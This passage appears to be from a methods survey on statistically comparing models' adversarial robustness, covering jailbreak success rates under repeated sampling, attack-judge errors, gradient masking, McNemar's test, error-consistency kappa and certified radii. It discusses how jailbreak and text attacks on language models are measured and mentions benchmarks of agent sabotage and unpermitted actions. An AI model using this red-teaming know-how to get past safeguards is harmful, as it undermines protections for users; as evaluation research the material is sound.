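Two models with the same one-try rate can differ greatly after several tries. Suppose that each try has a 0.5 probability of breaking any input for model A, while for model B half the inputs always break and the other half never do. Both have a one-try rate of 50%. After five tries, about 97% of A's inputs break (1 − 0.5⁵), but the figure for B is still 50% because further tries break no new inputs. For a given one-try rate, the five-try rate is highest when all inputs are equally vulnerable and lowest when each input always breaks or never does.

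This has caused confusion in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Their main example is a published comparison of two methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 31% came from a single response to each request. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and using a scoring program to pick the most promising one. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

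Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each under every setting. The settings included temperature, which controls how often a language model picks less likely words. Temperature can therefore change a language model's answer, unlike that of a classifier that always returns its top label. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them moved from almost zero to a small positive probability. These changes hardly affected the average, but even a small probability on each try can produce at least one success in 49 tries.

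Repeated tries can produce apparent success even when the input is unaltered. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to one model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. An earlier study reported a success rate of 88% on the same model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. That study used a different program to judge responses, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but repetition may account for much of the attack's apparent effect.

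The same applies to flips. A model that answers an unaltered input correctly 95% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 50 tries, so the unaltered input should get as many tries as the altered one. Hu and colleagues asked each unaltered question twice before the attack and excluded any that the model got wrong either time. When they sent the unaltered questions again later, fewer than 1 in 500 correct decisions changed, so random variation explains very little of their attacks' success.

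For a model with random outputs, the record should contain the number of successes and the number of tries instead of a single "broken" or "survived". One can then calculate the result for any smaller number of tries. With c successes in n tries, the chance that a random group of K of them contains at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K tries out of n. With two successes in ten tries and K = 5, this is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. If the record contains only the best result, there is no way to recover the one-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such problems often can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for this reason.

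An altered input that worked once may fail the next time. Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered input that does best on average over several calls to the model. The evaluator should then estimate its success probability from new calls, because an estimate from the calls used to select it will be too high on average.

Sometimes a person or a program has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and this adds another source of error. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

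TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes for one model and raises more false alarms for the other. A classifier with fixed labels avoids this problem, since anyone can check its answer against the correct one. But deciding whether an altered text still has its original label may require a judge, whose errors could likewise differ between the two models' altered texts.

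### Inputs that only seem to survive

An attack that uses a model's confidence to guide its search can fail because the confidence is uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. Raina and colleagues showed this with their film-review classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa, by changing only its temperature. With a very low temperature, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

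The model had not become more robust. Since temperature never changes a predicted label, every altered review that fooled the first version would also fool the second. TextFooler failed to find them because it looks for words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. For example, suppose a review's correct label leads the other by 2 in raw scores, and deleting a word cuts the lead to 1. At a temperature of 1, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, which marks the word as important. At a temperature of 0.05, it falls from almost exactly 1 to about 0.999999998. Both round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so deleting the word seems to have no effect.

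If someone compared the two versions input by input, at least 36.5% of the reviews would appear to be discordant pairs, even though both versions give the same answer to every possible text.

To undo the effect, Raina and colleagues recalibrated a copy of the model by adjusting its temperature on labelled reviews. They used this copy to search for altered reviews, then tested those reviews on the overconfident model. The table gives the overconfident model's accuracy under four attacks. TextFooler, BAE and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

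| Attack | Original temperature | Very low temperature | Very low, attacked through recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

A very high temperature had a smaller effect, raising accuracy under TextFooler to 20.98%. Recalibration did not lower it again. Raina and colleagues brought accuracy back down to 17.82% by searching directly for the temperature at which an attack on held-out reviews succeeded most often.

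The same illusion can arise by accident. One adversarial training method rescaled the gradients during training, which left the model almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. Its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 56.54%, but was only 18.36% after recalibration. Some gains remained after recalibration. A model trained at a temperature of 200 still had 26.83% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18.79% for a similar model that was trained normally and also recalibrated.

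Later work has taken up both findings. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained at high temperatures are much more robust to untargeted gradient-based attacks. This agrees with the genuine gain that Raina and colleagues found for text, but useless gradients would also make such attacks fail, so the result is convincing only if it also holds after rescaling and against gradient-free attacks. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text models, attributes the success of two methods to less confident predictions, which it describes as a remedy for the illusion. Less confident predictions can also hinder an attack's search, as the very high temperature did, so these models need the same checks.

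A fixed set of altered inputs avoids this illusion because it involves no search. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of models that screen text for safety, notes that rescaling the temperature does not change the number of flips in sets of paraphrases judged at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A shared set is therefore a useful check on separate attacks, though it is too biased to replace them.

Carlini and colleagues describe several other ways to check whether an attack is failing because it is weak rather than because the model is robust. Doubling the number of steps should not break many more inputs, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation should eventually break all of them. Attacks that use gradients should also do better than those that don't, on individual inputs as well as on average. If a gradient-free attack or random noise breaks more than a few inputs that survived the gradient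 attack, the gradients are probably misleading.

In a comparison of two models, a researcher can also test each model's survivors with the altered inputs that fooled the other model. In the running example, 160 inputs flip for B alone, and the researcher already has an altered version of each that fools B. Trying these on A takes 160 queries. If 30 of them fool A, those 30 survivals were false, so A's flips rise to 430 and the discordant pairs fall from 320 to 290. The inputs that flip for A alone need the same test on B, or the correction will favour B. This does not catch every false survival. When Raina and colleagues tried altered reviews that had fooled an ordinary model on an overconfident one, the overconfident model's accuracy fell, but not as far as it did after recalibration.

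## Testing whether two models fail on the same inputs

Two models can fail equally often but on different inputs, so whether they fail at the same rate and whether they fail on the same inputs need separate tests. Both tests depend on the discordant pairs, which are the b inputs that flip only for model A and the c inputs that flip only for model B. If the common set has N inputs, the attack success rates differ by (b − c)/N, and the models differ on a fraction (b + c)/N of the inputs. In the running example, b and c are both 160, so the success rates are equal even though the models differ on 320 inputs.

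### Do the models fail equally often?

Quinn McNemar introduced a test for this in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, because an input that flips for both models or for neither doesn't affect the difference between the rates. If the models are equally vulnerable, each discordant pair is like a coin toss, as likely to be a flip for A as for B. The statistic

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

then follows a standard normal distribution approximately. Many papers report its square, (b − c)²/(b + c). The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the true rates are equal. In the running example z is 0 and p is 1, so there is no evidence of unequal rates.

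The exact form of the test replaces the normal approximation with the coin-toss probabilities themselves. With n = b + c,

p = 2 · Σ C(n, x) / 2ⁿ, summed over x from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

or 1 if b and c are equal. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with 20 problems. One method solves eight that the other gets wrong, the reverse happens once, and the methods agree on the remaining 11. The exact p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 0.039, and would be the same if they agreed on 11,000.

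The exact form is too cautious, although statisticians have traditionally recommended it for small samples. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version falsely finds a difference, over 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%, while the ordinary z test's averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the example with 20 problems, it gives a p-value of 0.021.

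*NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents design scientific instruments, uses the exact form because the approximation is unreliable with few discordant pairs. This is a weak reason, since Fagerland and colleagues found that the z test's error rate never exceeded 5.3%, even with 10 to 30 pairs in total. The choice matters little with hundreds of discordant pairs.

With very few discordant pairs, no version of the test can give strong evidence of a difference. If all five discordant pairs favour the same model, the exact p-value is 0.0625, so the exact test needs at least six to reach 0.05. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) ran 48 such comparisons between human and AI judges of damaged recordings, with at most eight recordings in each. Only two comparisons reached 0.05, and in both the human judges flagged all eight recordings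 and the AI judge flagged none.

McNemar's test cannot show that two models fail on the same inputs. There are 0 discordant pairs with full overlap, 320 in the running example and 800 with no overlap, but b equals c in all three cases, so the p-value is always 1. The two robust image classifiers from the replacement study differ on 223 images, but b = 114 and c = 109 are so close that z is only 0.33 and p is 0.74.

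### What pairing gains

Now suppose that the 240 shared flips stay the same, but 180 inputs flip for A alone and 140 for B alone, so the success rates are 42% and 38%. McNemar's statistic is 40²/320 = 5.0, which gives p = 0.025 (0.029 in the exact form and 0.026 in the mid-p version). An unpaired test, which treats the two rates as if they came from different inputs, has a standard error of 2.19 percentage points for the difference. This gives z = 4/2.19 = 1.83 and p of about 0.07. At the conventional 0.05 threshold, the difference is significant in the paired test but not in the unpaired test.

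A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value because it gives the size of the difference. The paired standard error is

SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/N] / N

which here is √318.4/1000, or 1.78 percentage points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so A's success rate is between 0.5 and 7.5 points higher than B's. The unpaired interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points.

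Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general relation for any score, where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same inputs:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B

If the models tend to fail on the same inputs, r is positive and pairing makes the comparison more precise. Here r is about 0.34, which cuts the variance by about a third. Pairing only requires keeping the per-input results. *NeutronGym* compares two training seeds with an unpaired test on the grounds that the question is whether their rates differ, not on which instances. But McNemar's test, which is paired, also tests whether the rates differ, and it would probably have been more precise if both seeds faced the same instances.

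The interval also shows that a non-significant result may prove little. In the original running example, the interval extends from −3.5 to +3.5 points, so one model could still be a few points more vulnerable than the other. To show that the rates are practically equal, a researcher has to choose a tolerance before seeing the results, say 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its tolerance in advance.

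*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) uses paired testing to study language models that work in sequence on programming problems. The same model attempts 164 problems with and without an attack, so each pair compares two conditions for one model instead of two models. Here b counts the problems the model solved only without the attack, and c counts those it solved only under attack. When the sequence ended with a step that corrected the code, no comparison was significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The paper concludes that this step neutralizes the attack "in a statistical sense". That conclusion is too strong without a confidence interval, because 164 problems may be too few to detect a moderate effect. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a similar result more carefully, as no effect detectable at the design's power.

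### Measuring overlap beyond chance

Two models that each flip on 40% of inputs will share some flips even if their weaknesses are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with error consistency, which applies the statistic Cohen's kappa to whether two models are right or wrong on each input. They devised it to compare image networks with people, but it works equally well for flips.

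In the running example, the models have the same result on 240 + 440 inputs, so the observed agreement is 0.68. If their flips were unrelated, both would flip on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the inputs and neither on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so chance agreement is 0.52. For success rates p and q in general, it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that could be above chance:

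κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 if the models flip on exactly the same inputs, 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give it a more concrete meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If B copies A's result on a random share of inputs and otherwise flips independently at A's rate, kappa equals the share copied. In the running example, B would copy a third of A's results, so both models would flip on 0.4/3 + 0.16 × 2/3 = 0.24 of inputs, which matches the observed share.

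The raw overlap of flips, 240/560 or 43%, is easier to understand but isn't corrected for chance. If the two models' flips were unrelated, the overlap would still be 160/640, or 25%. The overlap also rises with the success rate, even among pairs of models with the same kappa, as the table shows.

| Success rate of each model | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Overlap of flips | Overlap by chance |
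|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 25% | 5% |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 43% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 88% | 82% |

At a success rate of 90%, an overlap of 88% is only a little more than chance, so it doesn't show that the two models have nearly identical weaknesses. Kappa is better for judging whether their weaknesses are similar, while the raw overlap is more useful for estimating how many of A's failures a second model might catch. A report can easily give both, along with the four counts.

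For the pair from the replacement study, observed agreement is 0.89 and chance agreement is 0.52, which gives a kappa of 0.77. These two classifiers are far more alike than A and B in which inputs they fail on. The counts include clean errors, so kappa for flips alone may differ.

A high kappa doesn't show that two models work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so two models that misclassify the same cat image count as agreeing even if one answers "dog" and the other "frog".

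### Why kappa depends on the success rates

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on how often each model fails. Klein and colleagues show that it can reach 1 only if both models have the same accuracy. Suppose an attack flips 40% of inputs for A and 10% for B, and all of B's flips are also flips for A. The overlap is as large as it can be, but observed agreement is only 0.70 and chance agreement is 0.58, so kappa is 0.29. A kappa of 0.25 would look low here, even though A would share more than 90% of B's flips. A difference in kappa between two pairs of models may therefore reflect only differences in how often the models fail.

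Kappa is 0 if an attack flips every input, or none, for only one of the models. If it flips every input for both, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined. This is a problem in practice because strong attacks often flip every input for undefended networks. Klein and colleagues advise aiming for an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. The equivalent here is a perturbation budget at which the attack flips roughly 25% of inputs for each model, and not close to 0% or 100%.

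Kappa also needs a confidence interval, which many studies omit. Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap. In the running example, this means drawing 1,000 inputs at random with replacement from the original 1,000, keeping A's and B's results for each input together, and recalculating kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. A standard formula for large samples gives an interval of about 0.27 to 0.39. With the same proportions but only 160 inputs, a number Geirhos and colleagues used in several experiments, the interval would be about 0.18 to 0.48.

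Such wide intervals can make a ranking unreliable. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark that ranks 52 vision models by their error consistency with people, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The reanalysis still supported the main finding that people agree with each other more than models agree with people.

Studies still use small samples. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people on 80 silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the level of consistency between people. Accuracy and kappa ranked 37% of the pairs of models in opposite orders. The study reports bootstrap intervals, and the broad conclusion that accuracy is a poor guide to error consistency seems safe, but with only 80 images, many of the individual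 reversals could be noise.

### A noise baseline

A kappa clearly above 0 is not very informative either, because some inputs are hard for almost any model. In the running example, 160 shared flips are expected by chance, and a count of 240 would almost never occur if the flips were unrelated. Anyone claiming that B's design has different weaknesses therefore needs a noise baseline, which is the overlap between A and a retrained copy of A.

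Two kinds of noise need measuring. Repeating the attack on the same trained model measures the attack's luck, and attacking copies trained with other random seeds adds the effect of training. The results might look like this (the first two rows are invented, and all success rates are 40%):

| Comparison | Discordant pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A, attacked twice | 30 | 0.94 |
| A and a retrained copy of A | 250 | 0.48 |
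| A and B | 320 | 0.33 |

Retraining A alone changes the result for 250 inputs, so with this baseline we would expect most of the 320 discordant pairs. Only the excess of 70 could be evidence of a difference in design.

A stronger attack can reduce the first kind of noise. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an image classifier's accuracy fell from 57.2% under a 100-step attack without restarts to 52.9% with 1,000 random restarts. The second figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, so a little of the drop may be due to sampling. Combining the same number of runs for each model therefore makes false survivals rarer. If the model is random, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing one random choice first, since an attack that fails even then is probably not working.

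More restarts do not reduce training noise, which can be very large. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits that differed only in their seeds. For each network, they counted how many of the same 100 images a program could prove safe from any permitted alteration. At one perturbation budget, the share proved safe averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, while the standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. None of the 11 papers on provable robustness that they surveyed reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. The networks seem to have had only ordinary training, so the variation may be smaller among networks trained to be provably robust.

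Seeds can change a model's overall robustness, or only which inputs are robust. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the number proved safe in each half. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so some seeds produced more robust networks overall. For photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31 and the standard deviation was mostly about 5 to 6 points, which is close to what we would expect if each seed mainly reshuffled which images were safe. Similarly, *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports that retrained copies of a network had the same overall accuracy and robustness, but the attack found adversarial examples in different places around an image for each copy.

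In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of several tasks and measured how often the copies agreed on unaltered text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two copies gave the same answer 94.8% of the time on average. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they did so only 79.1% of the time. Together with the mean accuracies of 85.1% and 68.4%, these figures give a rough kappa of about 0.79 for BoolQ and 0.52 for WiC. A kappa of 0.5 between two different designs would therefore be a sign of different weaknesses on BoolQ but not on WiC. There is no universal threshold, so the baseline has to come from the same task, attack and perturbation budget as the comparison.

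The baseline is still needed with McNemar's test, even for success rates, because the test accounts for the uncertainty from sampling inputs but treats the two trained models as fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one set of questions, and fewer on another. A significant difference between A and B therefore shows that these two trained models differ, but two copies of A might differ as much. Wang also warns that some seeds make training fail completely. A failed copy would inflate the baseline and make any other difference look small, so anyone who includes one should say so.

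To test whether two designs differ by more than copies of the same design do, one can train several copies of each and, for every pair of models, count the inputs on which only one of the two fails. These counts are not independent, because each model appears in many pairs, so the test has to shuffle the design labels among models rather than among pairs. Five copies of A and five of B can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the true division has the largest gap between the average count across groups and the average within them, p is 1/126, or 0.008. With three copies of each, there are only ten divisions and p can't fall below 0.1, so reaching 0.05 takes at least four of each. If B is a downloaded model that can't be retrained, reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 copies of A.

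### Related inputs

McNemar's test and the ordinary bootstrap assume that the inputs are independent. Paraphrases of one question or frames of one video are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the example with success rates of 42% and 38% are 200 texts in five versions each, and all versions of a text always have the same result. The 180 and 140 discordant pairs then come from only 36 and 28 texts, so z falls from 2.24 to 8/√64 = 1, and p rises from 0.025 to 0.32.

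Real groups are rarely so uniform. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which first add up each group's deviations from the average difference and then square the sums:

SE = (1/N) · √[Σ over groups (Σ over inputs in the group (dᵢ − d̄))²]

Here dᵢ is 1 if the input flips for A alone, −1 if it flips for B alone and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the average of the dᵢ. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of one model's score was about three times the naive one, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would. For kappa, the equivalent remedy is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with paraphrases of the same question.

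A few groups can also dominate a result. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* compares methods for finding planted bugs in several software packages. In one pooled test, 64 of the 105 discordant pairs came from a single package. The paper acknowledges that the test treats the pairs as independent, and it also reports results for each package separately.

Combining several models in one test causes the same problem. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents act only when they have permission, has 45 pairs of scenarios in each comparison. Pooling these pairs across models counts each scenario once per model, which makes the p-value too small, so the paper treats its pooled tests as descriptive only.

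### Many comparisons

A study of 17 models has 136 pairs to compare. If all 17 had the same true success rate, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about seven significant differences on average. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models, can first show whether the success rates differ at all, but not which ones differ.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With 136 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0004. The p-value of 0.025 from the example above would pass only if few other comparisons remained when it was tested. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method aims to keep false positives to 5% of the differences reported as significant, which may be enough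 for a first search through many models. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either method to all pairs, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

Some studies make no formal correction for multiple comparisons. *NeutronGym* contains more than a dozen tests and treats only p-values below 0.001 as confirmatory, which has much the same effect as a correction. *SudoBench* relies on patterns that recur in the same direction across many comparisons. This is weaker support than it seems, because every comparison uses the same scenarios, so a few unusual ones could produce the same pattern in all of them.

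The number of comparisons includes those that a researcher tried and dropped. Someone who tests ten attacks and five perturbation budgets on one pair of models has 50 chances to find a difference. Choosing one bundled attack and one budget in advance reduces this to a single test.

### How many inputs are enough

Miller's formula for the number of inputs takes a simple form for flips. If d is the expected share of discordant pairs and δ is the difference in success rates that the study should detect, then

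N = 7.85 · (d − δ²) / δ²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For a difference of 4 points with 32% discordant pairs, N is about 1,560. The example with 1,000 inputs had only about a 60% chance of detecting its 4-point difference, and could reliably detect only differences of 5 points or more. An unpaired comparison would need about 2,350 inputs for each model. Pairing helps more when the two models are more alike. With 11% discordant pairs, as in the replacement study, about 530 inputs are enough.

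These numbers refer to independent inputs in the common set, so the original test set has to be larger. If d is unknown, a small pilot can estimate it.

When a model's answers to the same input vary, testing each input repeatedly can replace some additional inputs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of two typical language models needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging doesn't help with a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, and even for a language model it leaves uncertain whether another 164 problems would give the same result.

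Estimating kappa takes a sample of similar size. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 inputs, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.06 in the running example. With 160 inputs the margin would be ±0.15, as large as the difference in the table above between the kappa for A and B and the kappa for two copies of A.

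## How easily each input breaks

The tests in the previous section treat all flips alike, but three other measures show how easily each input breaks. The smallest successful perturbation is the least an attacker has to change the input. The certified radius is a distance from the input within which the model's answer provably cannot change. The density of adversarial perturbations is the share of nearby alterations that cause an error.

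### The smallest successful perturbation

For an input x that a model answers correctly with the label y, the smallest successful perturbation has size

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the model's answer to x + δ is not y

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration δ, for example the largest change to any pixel. This is also the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface at which the model's answer changes. The attack success rate at a budget ε is the share of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε, so a list of these distances gives the success rate at every budget. Here are invented distances for five inputs and two models:

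| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | 5/255 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 6/255 |
| 3 | 3/255 | 3/255 |
| 4 | 7/255 | 7/255 |
| 5 | 12/255 | 10/255 |
| Flips at 8/255 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Flips at 4/255 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

At 8/255, the attack flips the same four inputs for both models, so there are no discordant pairs and kappa is 1. At 4/255, its success rate is 60% for A and 20% for B.

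Which of two models is more robust can even depend on the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that this can happen for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common. For any such lists, there are data and two classifiers, both perfect on clean inputs, such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. The data are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real models.

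Testing several budgets helps only if they fall in the range where inputs break. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports white-box success rates of 93.1% to 94.1% for one family of networks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and at least 99.5% for another. The paper interprets these flat curves as evidence that success rate and perturbation size measure different things. A simpler explanation is that 2/255 is already more than enough to break almost every input. If so, smaller budgets would have shown which inputs break more easily. The roughly 6% of inputs that survived 32/255 in the first family may also be a sign of a weak attack.

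### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack succeeds at 3/255, the smallest successful perturbation is at most 3/255 and may be smaller. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) therefore treats the distance to an adversarial image as an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. How tight the bound is depends on the attack.

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack that starts from an image the model assigns to another class. It uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary between this image and the original, then moves along the boundary towards the original. They compared it with two earlier attacks, C&W and DDN, on 1,000 images for each model. The table gives the median Euclidean distance to the adversarial examples for two classifiers of handwritten digits.

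| Attack | Adversarially trained model | Provably robust model |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 3.24 | 2.78 |
| DDN | 1.59 | 1.95 |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack | 1.15 | 1.62 |

By C&W, the adversarially trained model is harder to break. The two stronger attacks reverse the order.

Computing the exact distance is NP-hard for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) computed it for small networks, using about 2,250 images from each of two datasets. They also ran seven simple and advanced attacks on each image and kept the closest adversarial example. Its distance was on average 4.09% above the exact value for digits and 2.21% above it for CIFAR-10, and the error was regular enough to correct with a straight-line fit. These results are encouraging, but the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters,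 and the results exclude the 12% to 16% of cases in which the exact method did not finish.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to break an image. If an attack breaks an image at 3/255 for model A, and a certificate covers the same image up to 4/255 for model B, the image is certainly harder to break for B. If the ranges of possible sizes for A and B overlap, either model could be the harder one to break on that image.

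Randomized smoothing is a common source of certificates. The model classifies thousands of copies of an input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. Suppose this label's true share is at least p, and p is above one half. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, no alteration with a Euclidean size below

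R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. The guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because p comes from random samples. It also applies to the smoothed model and not to the underlying network.

The certified radius depends on how many noisy copies of the input are tested. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25, an input whose copies all get the same label has a radius of 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.80 with 10,000, so a fair comparison of two models requires the same number of copies for each. A radius of zero may also be due to the formula, since a version that includes the runner-up's share can sometimes certify an input when p is below one half.

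It is better to compare the radii input by input than to average them, because a useless model can have a very high average. For example, a model that always answers "cat" has an unlimited radius on every cat. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. They also found that existing training methods raised the average but made models less robust on hard inputs. They reached the best average on CIFAR-10 themselves, partly by discarding hard training inputs.

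### How many nearby perturbations cause an error

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, give an example with two inputs. The model answers correctly at 99% of the points near the first input and at only 1% of the points near the second. An attack can break both, but random noise would almost always break the second and rarely the first. They measure the difference as

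p(x) = P(the model's answer to x + noise equals its answer to x)

For an input that the model answers correctly, 1 − p(x) is the share of noisy copies that cause an error. Estimating this share directly requires about 10,000 copies per image and took an hour and 41 minutes for 50 images on an ordinary processor. Han and colleagues reduced the time to 8 seconds by treating the decision boundary near each image as flat. This approximation is most accurate when the noise is small. Softmax confidence was a worse estimate, partly because it does not depend on the noise level.

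Random noise is a poor model of an attacker, however, because adversarial examples usually occupy too little of the space around an image for random sampling to find them. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, instead estimate how many there are by restricting an attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, they first move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down at random by the full amount allowed. The attack then sets the direction for a growing number of these values until the model's answer changes. The adversarial sparsity is the average number of values the attack needs to control, and a higher sparsity means fewer perturbations change the answer.

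An undefended network had a sparsity of 56.8, while every adversarially trained network scored above 200. Compressing the images before classification raised the undefended network's sparsity to 80.9, but its robust accuracy was still 0%, so the compression seems to have removed some adversarial perturbations without fully protecting any image.

Among the robust networks, sparsity and robust accuracy often gave opposite rankings. One network had 47.19% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 277, and another had 65.83% and 202. Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only for images that the attack breaks. They suggest that the stronger network withstands attacks on the easier images, which leaves the most vulnerable ones in its average. If so, the two sparsity figures are averages over different sets of images, and the comparison should use only images that the attack breaks for both networks.

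### Why the measures rank inputs differently

In a linear model with two classes, the measures give the same value. An input at distance d from the boundary keeps its predicted class under Gaussian noise with probability Φ(d/σ), and putting this into the smoothing formula gives R = d.

With more than two classes, the smallest successful perturbation and the error rate under noise can disagree. If the noise has standard deviation σ = d, a single flat boundary at distance d causes errors in 16% of noisy copies. Adding a second boundary at the same distance, at right angles to the first, raises this to 29%, but the smallest successful perturbation is still d. Curved boundaries can also make the two measures disagree. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) gives an example in which one point is much closer to the boundary than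 another, but random changes are equally likely to cause an error at both.

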